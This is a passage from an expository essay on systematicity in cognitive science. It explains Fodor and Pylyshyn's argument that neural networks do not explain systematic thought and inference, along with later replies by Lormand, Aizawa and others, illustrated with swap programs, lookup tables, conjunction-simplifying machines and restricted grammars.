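# Systematicity and the separation of content from operations in symbol systems and neural networks

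## Symbols, variables, operations and neural networks

Minds, and perhaps some machines, are systematic, meaning that the ability to handle one structure comes with the ability to handle others built from the same parts. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". The traditional explanation in cognitive science is that thinking works like a computer program that manipulates symbols, with operations that apply to a given form regardless of what fills it. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks provide no comparable explanation unless they merely implement a symbol system. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have disputed this ever since. A one-line program is enough to introduce most of the technical vocabulary they use.

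### A program that swaps

The program takes any relation with two arguments and exchanges them:

`swap( R(x, y) ) = R(y, x)`

Given `loves(John, Mary)`, the program returns `loves(Mary, John)`. Given `taller(Everest, Snowdon)`, it returns `taller(Snowdon, Everest)`, which is false, but the program only rearranges expressions and doesn't check whether they are true.

"John", "Mary" and "loves" are symbols. A symbol is a discrete, repeatable token that stands for something and can be part of a larger expression. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon defined symbols as physical patterns that can occur as components of expressions. In their account, an expression designates, or stands for, an object if a system that has the expression can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. "Repeatable" means that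 one type of symbol can have many tokens, or occurrences. For example, the expression `loves(John, John)` contains two tokens of the type `John`.

A constituent is a part of a complex representation that is itself a representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of "John ran and Mary jumped", in which "John ran" is a constituent but "ran and Mary" is not, because it has no meaning of its own.

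The letters x and y in the program are variables. Each marks a role, a position in a structure that different contents can occupy. The content that occupies it on a given occasion is the variable's value, or the role's filler. When the program runs on `loves(John, Mary)`, it binds x to John and y to Mary. Binding records which filler occupies which role, which the parts alone do not specify. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same unordered collection of parts, {John, loves, Mary}, so a system that kept only the collection could not tell who loves whom.

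The program also illustrates indirection, which is reaching a value through a pointer or variable instead of handling the value itself. The rule contains the variable x, not the name John. Programmers took some time to get used to this idea. Newell and Simon recalled that in the early days of list processing, a 1956 technique that let a list hold the addresses of other lists, colleagues kept asking where the data were. They expected some final list to hold the actual content and found it strange that there were only symbols designating further symbol structures.

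### The same task as a lookup table

For a fixed vocabulary, a lookup table can do everything the program does. Each row pairs one input with its output, and the machine finds the row that matches. With n names and r relations, the table needs r × n² rows, if it includes cases like `loves(John, John)`. The program needs only its one rule and a list of the vocabulary.

| Names | Table rows per relation | Rows the next name adds | Vocabulary entries the next name adds to the program |
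|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 21 | 1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 201 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,001 | 1 |

The gap grows much faster once an argument can be an expression, as in "John's loving Mary caused Bill's hating Sue". With ten names and one relation whose arguments can be names or expressions, there are 100 expressions to swap without nesting, 12,100 (110²) with up to one level of nesting, and about 147 million (12,110²) with up to two. If nesting were unlimited, the table would have to be infinite, but the rule would still be one line long.

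Fodor and Pylyshyn dismiss storing all the input-output pairs as an inappropriate trick, unreasonable in practice even for finite tasks if they demand enough memory. For systematicity, a more important difference than size is that the rows of a table are independent. Deleting the row for `loves(John, Mary)` leaves every other row working, whereas a programmer would have to write an exception into the program to produce the same gap. A small table with every row present behaves exactly like the program on the names it covers, so telling them apart requires looking inside or testing a new name.

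### Two ways to keep operations apart from content

"Separating operations from content" can mean two things that are easy to run together. They deserve separate names, and formality and generality will do.

An operation is formal if it depends on a symbol's form and not on its meaning. The idea comes from mathematical logic, which Newell and Simon describe as having become a game played with meaningless tokens under purely syntactic rules. The swap program is formal because it would take the same steps if "loves" meant *is north of* and "John" named a town in Norway.

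A rule is general if it is stated over a variable and leaves the value open. The swap program is also general, since x can be any name. The lookup table is formal because it compares the shape of the input with the shape of each row, without using their meanings, but it is not general because it contains no variable.

Conversely, a rule can be general without being formal. One such rule infers R(y, x) from R(x, y) for any x and y, and any relation R that by its meaning holds in both directions. The rule takes "Ann is married to Bob" to "Bob is married to Ann", but does not apply to "Ann loves Bob". It is general with respect to the people, since x and y can be anyone. It is not formal, because whether it applies depends on what the relation word means. A programmer who wanted a machine to follow the rule would probably attach a tag to "married to" and have the machine check for the tag. The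 operation would then be formal, and it would respect the meanings of the words only as long as the right words were tagged.

The classical view of the mind adopts much the same strategy on a large scale. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, it rests on the idea that one can design a language whose syntax mirrors the aspects of meaning that matter for inference, and build a machine whose operations respond to that syntax. Their standard example is the operation that takes any representation of the form P&Q and produces P. It turns A&B into A, and (A or B or C)&(D or E or F) into (A or B or C). An operation is structure-sensitive if it applies to any representation of a given form, whatever the constituents mean. A classical architecture is a system whose representations have constituents and whose operations are structure-sensitive.

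In this picture, formality is meant to explain how a physical device can reason at all. The device responds to the physical shapes of its symbols, and if its rules are well chosen, it will derive true conclusions from true premises. Generality explains why thinkers who have one ability also have related ones. A thinker who can infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold" can also infer "the shop is shut" from "the shop is shut and the bus is late", because the same operation produces both inferences.

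Some philosophers accept the generality and reject the formality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the language of thought describes their worry that if a thought's syntax accounts for all its effects, its meaning accounts for none. Yet the fact that an intention concerns the grocery store seems to help explain where a person walks. These philosophers prefer a view on which the operation that detaches P from P&Q may well be sensitive to the meaning of "and" but is insensitive to the meanings of P and Q, so it still applies to every conjunction. This version accounts for families of inferences as well as the original does. The classical explanation of systematicity could therefore survive without formality, at least for the logical words, but not without generality.

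### Systematicity and its neighbours

Systematicity means that some cognitive capacities depend on others with related structure, so a mind that has one also has the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn call a mind without systematicity "punctate". Such a mind might be able to think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John.

Unlike systematicity, which is a property of abilities, compositionality is a property of meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) takes as its reference point the formulation that a complex expression's structure and the meanings of its constituents together determine its meaning. Productivity is the capacity to form and process indefinitely many new structures, such as "John's daughter", "John's daughter's daughter" and so on. In machine learning, generalisation is correct performance on cases that were not in the training examples.

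These properties often occur together in people, but a system can have some without the others, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for all. Suppose a program accepts "John loves Mary", "John's daughter loves Mary", "John's daughter's daughter loves Mary" and every longer sentence in the series, but has no rule that allows Mary to come first. It is productive and its sentences are compositional, but it is not systematic. The swap program restricted to ten names, one relation and no nesting is systematic but not productive, because it handles only one hundred expressions.

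Chess notation, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on compositionality, is a good example of systematicity without compositionality. "Nb5" records that a knight moves to the square b5, but not which knight or from where. Readers work that out by following the game from the opening position. They can follow games they have never seen, and any recombination of the familiar symbols that makes a legal move, so their understanding is productive and systematic. Yet the parts of "Nb5" and their arrangement do not determine the move. One can reasonably defend compositionality by replying that "Nb5" means only "some knight moves to b5" and that the reader supplies the rest, so the verdict depends heavily on what one counts as the meaning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the general point that compositionality can explain systematicity, but the observation that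 a system is systematic does not entail that it is compositional.

Generalisation needs the most care of the four, because it comes in degrees. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, revive a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994 for systems that learn language:

- A weakly systematic learner copes with new sentences only if each word has already appeared in the same syntactic position during training. It can process "Mary loves John" if it has met Mary as a subject and John as an object in other sentences.
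- A quasi-systematic learner can do the same when one clause sits inside another.
- A strongly systematic learner copes with words in positions they never occupied in training. It can process "Mary loves John" even if Mary had only ever been an object.

Hadley thought strong systematicity the closest to what people do.

The scale matters because a system can pass a test by memorisation, as a lookup table containing the test items would. Vegner and colleagues therefore distinguish systematic behaviour from systematic representations. They object that many benchmarks measure behaviour, although their designers claim to be answering Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose argument was about representations. The objection seems fair. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science observes that people, too, may have memorised a stock phrase such as "better late than never", even though it has a compositional analysis.

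### Neural networks

A neural network is a set of simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the weight on its link, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function. A unit with inputs a₁ to aₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ outputs f(w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b), where b is an adjustable constant and f might, for instance, turn every negative total into zero. Psychologists who used such networks as models of the mind in the 1980s were called connectionists, and the models of that period are usually called connectionist networks. The network has no central processor and no memory locations for storing symbols. It stores what it learns from experience in its weights.

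Training sets those weights, which usually start at random values. The network receives an example and produces an output. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates how the error would change with a small change in each weight, and every weight is moved slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many thousands or billions of steps, the outputs may be very good, though nobody has written a rule. To train a network to swap, a researcher would present pairs such as `loves(John, Mary)` and `loves(Mary, John)`, hold some pairs back, and test on those. The trained network might work like the program, like the table, or like something in between, and the training procedure alone does not determine which.

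A neural network can run a symbol system. Both sides in 1988 agreed that one can wire threshold units together to carry out the operations of an ordinary computer, within the limits of finite hardware. The network is then an implementation, the lower-level machinery that realises a system described at a higher level, and the higher-level program explains any systematicity. The open question is whether networks can achieve systematicity in some other way.

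The activity of a group of units in a neural network at one moment is a list of numbers, or vector. A designer can reserve one unit for John and another for Mary, but trained networks mostly use distributed representations, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. John might be (0.9, −0.2, 0.4) and Mary (0.8, −0.3, 0.5). Since similar items tend to get similar vectors, what a network learns about one carries over to others like it, so the network can generalise without variables. But a distributed pattern doesn't necessarily have constituents. Fodor and Pylyshyn insist that a pattern can be spread over a thousand units and still be atomic, meaning that none of its parts represents anything by itself. A vector for John also doesn't record whether he is the one who loves or the one who is loved. Some vector codes bind fillers, such as John,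 to roles, such as the one who loves, but they need a further operation to combine the two.

Most modern language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer assigns a vector to each token of text (a word or piece of a word), revises those vectors through a stack of layers, and uses the last token's final vector to assign a probability to every possible next token. Training consists largely of predicting the next token across an enormous body of text.

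The layers move information between positions by a mechanism called attention. From the vector at each position, the layer computes three more by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. ("Value" here is the engineers' word for the content that gets passed along, and does not mean the filler of a role.) The query at one position is then compared with the keys at the positions it can see. The comparison is a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so a high score means a good match. With qᵢ for the query at position i, kⱼ for the key at position j and d for their length, the share of attention that i gives to j is

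aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

and position i receives the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its share. Suppose the scaled scores for "John", "loves" and "Mary" are 3, 0 and 0. John's position then gets about 91 per cent of the attention and the other two get between 4 and 5 per cent each, so what arrives is mostly John's value vector.

This looks rather like indirection. If the key at John's position marks him as the one who loves, a query for "the one who loves" will fetch whatever is there, and would fetch Ahmed if the sentence were about him instead. But the selection is a matter of degree, and the layer computes its keys from the same vectors that carry the content. A key may therefore depend on who the lover is as well as on his role, and nothing in a transformer's design forces it to learn keys that mark only roles.

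## Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that the networks of the 1980s could be systematic but did not have to be. They accepted that someone could wire a network to handle both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". But someone could just as easily wire one to handle only one of these sentences, so knowing that a mind is a network would give no reason to expect it to have both abilities. People who have one ability also have the other, and Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a theory of the mind should explain why.

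Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint is that neural networks don't explain systematicity, even if they behave systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate this in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) with an imaginary population whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list is probably the most efficient way to store such a small language, and a mind that used it would behave perfectly. But the list doesn't explain why every mind in the population has all four sentences, since a mind could equally well have a list of three.

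The dispute also concerns only what Fodor and Pylyshyn call the cognitive level, meaning any level at which a system's states represent things in the world. They use "architecture" to mean roughly the basic operations and resources available for working on representations. Connectionists agreed that minds have representational states, but disagreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn about how representations are related to one another and what processes can do with them.

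### What makes an architecture classical

In a connectionist model, as Fodor and Pylyshyn read it, the bearers of content are nodes, where a node is either a single unit or a group of units. The only basic relation between nodes is causal: activity in one raises or lowers activity in another. In a classical model the bearers of content are expressions, which also stand in structural relations, above all the relation of part to whole. Two claims define the classical view:

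1. Representations have a combinatorial syntax and semantics. Some are atomic and others are molecular, which means that they have constituents, and these may be atomic or molecular in turn. Their semantics is compositional.
2. Processes are structure-sensitive. They turn any representation of one form into a representation of another.

Fodor and Pylyshyn mean both claims literally, as claims about the brain. If F gives the physical state that encodes an expression, there must be some physical relation B such that

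F[P&Q] = B(F[P], F[Q])

for any expressions P and Q. Applying the rule twice to (A&B)&C gives B(B(F[A], F[B]), F[C]), so the relation that joins A to B also joins A&B to C. B need not be closeness in space. In an ordinary computer, symbols that are neighbours in an expression may lie scattered through the physical memory.

The physical structure must also cause the system's behaviour. A system that stored structured expressions but whose processes did not depend on that structure would meet the claim about representations but not the one about processes, so it would not be classical. The definition does allow many symbolic operations at once, and it does not require a central executive.

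### Two machines that infer A from A&B

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two simple machines to show what the definition excludes. The connectionist machine has three nodes, labelled "A&B", "A" and "B", with links from the "A&B" node to the other two. The machine infers A from A&B when the active "A&B" node activates the "A" node.

The classical machine has a tape on which it writes expressions such as A, B, A&B, C&D and A&C&D. It responds to any expression of the form P&Q by writing P, so if A&B appears, it writes A.

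Both machines can infer A from A&B. On the tape, a token of A&B literally contains a token of A, whereas the node labelled "A&B" is only connected to the node labelled "A". The tape machine can therefore already make the same inference from C&D, while the connectionist machine needs three new nodes and two new links.

A diagram of the network can make this hard to see, because the label "A&B" contains the letter "A", but the label is not part of the machine. Relabelling the node "Tuesday" would not change how activation flows, whereas changing the "&" on the classical machine's tape to "or" would stop that machine from writing A. Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that a builder may use labels to decide which nodes to connect, as in a theorem-proving network that a colleague had recently designed, but the labels have no effect on how the network reasons once it is running.

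The links in such a diagram can also be mistaken for grammatical relations, like the lines linguists draw between words to show the structure of a sentence. A link between two nodes of a network means only that one sends activation to the other, and cannot mean that one is the subject or object of the other.

### Why a distributed code need not have constituents

Connectionists could object that real networks seldom give each thought its own unit, and that if a thought is a pattern over many units, it surely has parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that these parts are not constituents. The constituents of a representation are themselves representations, whereas units are the material a pattern is made of. Similarly, a printed letter "A" is made of thousands of specks of ink that are not themselves symbols.

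In some networks, the units have meanings of their own. For example, the concept *cup* might be a pattern over features such as *has a handle*. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that this feature is part of the definition of a cup, not part of an expression. Similarly, "unmarried man" defines "bachelor" but is not a piece of the word, whereas "Mary" is a piece of the sentence "John loves Mary".

A more promising idea is to build the roles into the features, so that the thought that John loves Mary becomes the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}. This distinguishes it from the thought that Mary loves John. It breaks down when someone has two thoughts at once. If John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the set is

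{John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}

and the set for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" is exactly the same. One could add more specific features, such as *agent of a loving of Mary*, but then the number of basic features approaches the number of sentences in the language. Fodor and Pylyshyn recall an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

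Even without the explosion, the proposal would leave systematicity unexplained. *John-agent* and *John-patient* are atomic features, so they are no more closely related to each other than either is to *has a handle*, even though both labels contain "John". A mind could therefore have one without the other. One remedy is to give the features an internal structure in which John and the agent role are separate parts, but Fodor and Pylyshyn regard that as accepting the classical view. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky later tried to keep roles and fillers separate in a vector code without accepting the classical view.

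These replies show that a distributed code may lack constituents. It is less clear that they extend the whole argument to distributed networks. Lormand's *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (1991) points out that the extension rests on a single sentence in a footnote, where Fodor and Pylyshyn assert that nothing relevant changes if each node in the example is really a pattern over a cluster of units. Lormand takes them to be imagining a separate cluster for each node. The argument would then carry over, because a network can have one cluster without having another, just as it can have one unit without having another. But in many networks the patterns overlap. When two thoughts are different patterns over the same units, a network with the units for one also has the units for the other. The network still needs a way to produce both patterns. Lormand describes this as a problem of programming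 rather than hardware, and Fodor and Pylyshyn gave no reason to think it insoluble.

Lormand's point seems right, and it matters because people went on to build networks with overlapping patterns. It leaves a gap in the argument but doesn't refute the conclusion, which Lormand defends on other grounds. A network may have all the units it needs to represent "the girl loves John" and still have no tendency to produce the pattern for it.

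### The systematicity of thought

Before 1988, the standard argument for structured representations began from productivity. People can in principle understand indefinitely many sentences, and a finite brain could do that only by combining parts. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, the psychologists who led the connectionist revival, did not accept that this ability was essential to human thought. They pointed to sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which are grammatical but which most readers cannot understand. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed the difficulty to limited memory, and observed that people easily understand the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, which also puts clauses inside clauses. But they preferred to argue from systematicity, which could support the same conclusion without assuming that people's abilities are unlimited.

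Fodor and Pylyshyn begin with evidence from language. A tourist with a phrase book could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like that, though they may know "cat" and not "deciduous conifer", so systematicity concerns how people combine words, not which words they know. Fodor and Pylyshyn then move from language to thought. If understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, anyone who understands both sentences about John and the girl can think both thoughts.

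Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the claim to animals. An unsystematic animal might be able to learn to choose a picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, but not one in which a triangle is larger than a square. They were "prepared to bet" that animals are not generally like this, but allowed exceptions for special stimuli such as the outline of a predator, which an animal may recognise as an unanalysed whole. They cited no experiments for this. They did not test people either, and thought nobody could plausibly deny that people are systematic. Later researchers have questioned how far human systematicity goes.

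One can set out the argument as follows:

1. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and their other thoughts come in similar families.
2. This is not an accident, so a theory of cognitive architecture must explain it.
3. To think a thought is to have a mental representation with the corresponding content.
4. If mental representations have constituents that keep their meanings from one representation to the next, then a mind that can form the representation of John loving the girl already has everything it needs to form the representation of the girl loving John.
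5. If mental representations are atomic nodes with only causal links between them, then having one gives no reason to expect the other.
6. Nobody has proposed another mechanism that would produce systematicity.
7. Therefore mental representations have constituents, and the mind is not a connectionist network at the cognitive level.

Both sides accepted premise 3. A small grammar illustrates the reasoning behind premise 4. In this grammar, a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase always make a sentence, "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and "loves" is a transitive verb. Then "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl" are all sentences. The grammar has no separate entry for any of these sentences, so none of them could be missing on its own.

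Premise 5 is that a collection of nodes is like a list, and any collection of items is a possible list. In the four-sentence language, there are 15 ways to choose one or more sentences from aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, and each is a possible list. A mind that has R and combines it freely with the names it knows can have only three of these collections: aRa alone if it knows only a, bRb alone if it knows only b, or all four sentences if it knows both. With ten names there are 100 sentences and about 10³⁰ possible lists, but such a mind can have only 1,023 of them, one for each non-empty selection of names. So a classical mind may be unable to think about John, but if it can think about both John and the girl, it can relate them by R in either order.

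The rule does this only "by default", as Goodale and Mascarenhas put it. A designer could divide the names into two classes and write a rule that lets John occupy only the first position. They reply that such a system would be more complicated and would need special justification. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa has denied that the classical view explains systematicity any better than connectionism does, and *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) endorses his objection.

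Premise 4 also requires the parts to keep their meanings. Knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is not enough to understand "the man kicked the bucket" as a report of a death, and Fodor and Pylyshyn note that the idiom is unsystematic. If "loves" changed its meaning whenever its subject changed, understanding "John loves the girl" would be little help in understanding "the girl loves John". Stable meanings also explain why thoughts that become available together are related in content. Someone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, but may not be able to think that quarks are made of gluons.

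The argument depends most on premise 6. A connectionist could add a rule that no network in nature has a node for aRb unless it also has one for bRa. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that this restates the fact to be explained. The connectionist still has to describe a mechanism that makes the rule hold, and Fodor and Pylyshyn knew of only one, classical architecture. The argument is therefore an inference to the best available explanation, and a new proposal could overturn it.

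Evolution is one possible explanation of systematicity. Lormand considers an insect with four innate thoughts: warm food is near, cold food is near, warm water is near, and cold water is near. Each could be a separate node, and natural selection could explain why every insect has all four. Lormand doubts that this explanation extends to people, because they have vast numbers of thoughts, many of them not innate, and different people have different thoughts. Evolution could hardly have given each person a node for every thought about a colleague or a new brand of telephone. It could have given people an architecture that makes their thoughts systematic, but Fodor and Pylyshyn would then ask what that architecture was.

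### The systematicity of inference

A mind could think every thought in a family and still reason about them erratically, so Fodor and Pylyshyn give a separate argument about inference. They claim that people who can draw one inference of a given logical type can generally draw others of the same type, unless the premises become too long or complicated. For example, anyone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" and from "John and Mary and Susan and Sally went to the store" can also infer it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store".

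A network could easily have that gap. Its node for P&Q&R is no more closely related to its node for P&Q than to any other, so a designer could link one of them to P but not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine a mind that can simplify premises with one, three or five conjuncts but not two, four or six, and another that can simplify only the premises it acquired on Tuesdays. If the network learns its links instead, they say it learns them from statistics such as how often A&B and A have been active together. The inferences it could make would then depend on which pairs had appeared in its training.

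The tape machine has one operation for all these cases. Fodor and Pylyshyn do not specify how it recognises an expression of the form P&Q, but a simple procedure is enough:

1. Read the expression from left to right. Add one to a counter at every opening bracket and subtract one at every closing bracket.
2. Stop at the first "&" that comes up while the counter is at zero.
3. Copy everything to the left of that "&", leaving off the outer brackets if there are any.

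| Expression on the tape | Value of P | Value of Q | What the machine writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A&B | A | B | A |
| A&B&C | A | B&C | A |
| (A&B)&C | A&B | C | A&B |
| (A or B or C)&(D or E or F) | A or B or C | D or E or F | A or B or C |

In (A&B)&C, the counter is at one when the machine reaches the first "&", so the machine skips it and stops at the second. It writes A&B, which also has the form P&Q, so running the machine again gives A. In the last row P is a complex expression, but the machine's only extra work is copying more characters.

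The procedure separates form from content by checking each character only to see whether it is a bracket or an "&". It copies or ignores everything else without distinguishing an A from a D, or a thought about Mary from a thought about the weather. P is a variable whose value the machine moves without examining. As with the swap program, a programmer would have to add an exception to remove the inference from A&B&C while keeping the inference from A&B.

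This explains why the machine treats conjunctions alike, but not why its inferences are valid. Inferring P from P&Q is valid because "&" means that P&Q is true only if P is true. The method depends on a language in which form is a reliable guide to meaning, and English is only roughly such a language. "The flag is red, white and blue" does not imply that the flag is blue, and "John and Mary are friends" cannot be shortened to "John are friends". Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that either people do not think in English, or the relation between syntax and meaning in thought is subtler than it is in the standard languages of logic.

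Inference also depends on words keeping the same meaning. If turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" names the same relation each time. Smolensky had suggested that a word's meanings in different contexts might bear only a family resemblance to one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that similarity is not enough. Nor is it enough for all the relations to be transitive, where a relation is transitive if its holding between A and B and between B and C means that it holds between A and C. "Furrier than" is also transitive, but it doesn't follow from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris" that turtles are slower than Ferraris.

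Systematic thought and systematic inference therefore depend on different defining features of a classical architecture. Shared constituents explain why a mind that can think one thought can also think related ones, and structure-sensitive operations explain why it treats those thoughts alike in inference. A theory that accepted constituents but allowed only association between them would explain systematic thought but not systematic inference. Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute such a theory to the philosopher David Hume, who thought of ideas as something like pictures with meaningful parts.

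### The dilemma for connectionists

McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, states the resulting dilemma for connectionists. If they cannot explain the systematicity of thought, they do not have an adequate theory of cognitive architecture, and if they explain it by implementing a classical architecture, they do not have an alternative to the classical theory that thinking is symbol manipulation.

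The dilemma is partly a later simplification. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to chatGPT*, observe that one could also read the 1988 paper as making a single objection, that networks cannot explain compositionality. They find it useful to keep the two apart because only one of them is a prediction about behaviour. If networks cannot reproduce systematic behaviour, experiments should expose the failure, whereas the charge of mere implementation applies even to a network that passes every test. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves end with four options for connectionists:

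- They can insist that mental representations have no structure, and leave systematicity and productivity unexplained.
- They can accept structured representations but keep association as the only mental process. This is Hume's position, and it fails to explain systematic inference.
- They can treat networks as a theory of how the brain implements a classical architecture.
- They can give up the claim that networks are a general model of the mind, and keep them for those processes that really do consist of statistical inference.

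These options are not exhaustive, because someone might propose representations with non-classical structure and operations that respond to it. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote in 1988 that there were "no serious proposals" for putting constituent structure into connectionist architectures, but they did not prove that it could not be done. A central disagreement since then has been whether a successful proposal would be an alternative to a classical system or another implementation of one. Chalmers argued in 1993 that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument must contain a structural flaw, because if it worked against networks in general, it would also work against networks that implement a classical system.

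### What they concede about implementation

Fodor and Pylyshyn do not object to networks as a theory of implementation. They deny only that a system can have both structured representations and a connectionist architecture at the cognitive level.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also use the distinction between levels to answer the usual arguments for connectionism. One is the "hundred-step constraint". A neuron takes tens of milliseconds to fire, and people can recognise a word in well under a second, so a program that ran one neural step at a time could take only about a hundred steps. They reply that this rules out a brain that works like the hardware of an ordinary computer, but not one that processes symbols, since a classical system can carry out many symbolic operations at once. They answer the argument from resistance to damage in the same way. A classical system could spread each symbol over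 a wide area of the brain, so that injury to a small part of that area would do little damage.

If networks only implement classical systems, the facts about how units excite one another may be no more useful to psychologists studying thought than the physics of molecules is to geologists studying rivers. Networks depend on chemistry, and chemistry on quantum mechanics, but nobody proposes to replace psychology with either. Connectionists would also have to redescribe many of their models as theories of how cognition is implemented. As they stand, those models are theories of cognition itself, because they assign meanings to nodes and explain thought as the spread of activation among them.

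Fodor and Pylyshyn argue persuasively that implementing a symbol system in a neural network would not refute the classical theory, but the implementation could still be interesting. Russin and colleagues acknowledge that it could inform theorists who want to know how a brain realises symbols. And if symbols emerged in a network trained without them, whoever trained it would presumably want to know how.

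### Why explicit rules are not the issue

Fodor and Pylyshyn warn that the dispute between the classical view and connectionism is not about whether rules are explicit, and *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) repeats the warning. Connectionists often described the classical view as the claim that the mind consults written rules as it works, and offered networks, which store knowledge in their connection weights, as the alternative. Fodor and Pylyshyn regard this as a misunderstanding.

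A classical machine must represent its data explicitly, but its program can be built into its wiring. A pocket calculator represents numbers as strings of digits and adds them by treating each digit according to its place, but it need not store the rules of addition. The tape machine could likewise be wired to derive P from P&Q without having "from P&Q, infer P" written on its tape. Similarly, a program that analyses English sentences must build explicit descriptions of their structure, but it need not store an explicit grammar.

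No machine could have all its rules written down. Fodor and Pylyshyn refer to Lewis Carroll's story "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", in which the Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but will not draw the conclusion until Achilles writes down the rule that permits it. The Tortoise then asks for another rule that permits the use of that one, and so on without end. At some point a reasoner has to act in accordance with a rule without looking it up.

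Showing that a mental process uses no explicit rules therefore does not refute the classical view. But if psychologists found that people learn a grammar by forming and consulting explicit rules, that would be a problem for connectionists, because a rule is itself a structured expression and a mind needs structure-sensitive operations to apply it. To find out whether a trained network is classical, one should therefore look for a representation of P inside the representation of P&Q, and for an operation that depends on its being there, rather than search the weights for a stored rule such as "from P&Q, infer P".

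## Does symbolic structure explain systematicity?

A machine can have symbols with constituents, and operations that respond to those constituents, and still be able to form "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Aizawa raised this objection in the 1990s and developed it in his book *The Systematicity Arguments*. If he is right, the classical theory has the same defect that Fodor and Pylyshyn found in neural networks.

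### Symbolic systems with gaps

*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* describes Aizawa's example of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Its alphabet is John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of these sentences with the names exchanged. The machine is therefore not systematic, although it is compositional in that the meaning of each sentence depends on the meanings and order of its constituents.

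Goodale and Mascarenhas get a similar result by changing one clause of a grammar. In a language with names a, b and c and a relation R, the usual rule is that tRu is a sentence if t and u are names. The changed rule requires t to come from a class containing only a, and u from a class containing b and c, so the grammar forms aRb but not bRa. Their own version uses a three-place relation, as in "Ann introduced Bill to Claire", and the change cuts the number of sentences from 27 to 4.

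One might reply that a and b have become different kinds of symbol, like a noun and a verb, so nobody should expect them to be interchangeable. This reply does not apply to a grammar described in *Categorial Compositionality* (Phillips and Wilson, 2010). In it, John and Mary can each be the one who loves and the one who is loved, but the grammar cannot form "Mary loves John". Two rules are enough to produce such a gap, one allowing "John loves" before any name and the other allowing "loves Mary" after any name.

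| Grammar | Sentences it forms from a, b and c |
|---|---|
| Any name first, any name second | all nine |
| Only a first, only b or c second | aRb, aRc |
| Either a first and any name second, or any name first and b second | aRa, aRb, aRc, bRb, cRb |

Making the grammar recursive, so that its rules can apply to their own results, doesn't help. A recursive rule for "not" ensures that a system with aRb also has not-aRb, not-not-aRb and so on, but bRa can still be missing.

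Such gaps are typical. Suppose a grammar for ten names has a single rule that draws the first name in a sentence from one non-empty set of names and the second from the same set or another. There are 1,023 choices for each set, so there are 1,046,529 possible rules, each generating a different collection of sentences. Only 1,023 of these collections are systematic, those in which the two sets are the same. A grammar with no limit on its number of rules can have a separate rule for each sentence, so it can generate any collection.

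So constituents alone don't explain systematicity. The unrestricted rule produces it by applying to every name in the same way, whereas the restricted rule depends on which name it is given. The classical requirement that operations depend only on form allows the restricted rule too, because a designer can always count "being an a-type name" as part of a symbol's form. Both rules are therefore formal, but the restricted one is less general.

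### The standard that Fodor and McLaughlin set

The gaps matter because Fodor had wanted connectionists to show that systematicity follows from their architecture, not merely that the architecture permits it. In 1990 he and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky's attempt to build a systematic network. They conceded that Smolensky could probably wire a network to represent aRb if and only if it represented bRa, but said he could equally well wire it to represent aRb if and only if it represented some unrelated thought, zSq. They thought it was a law of nature that nobody can think aRb without being able to think bRa, so any theory should explain why systematicity must occur.

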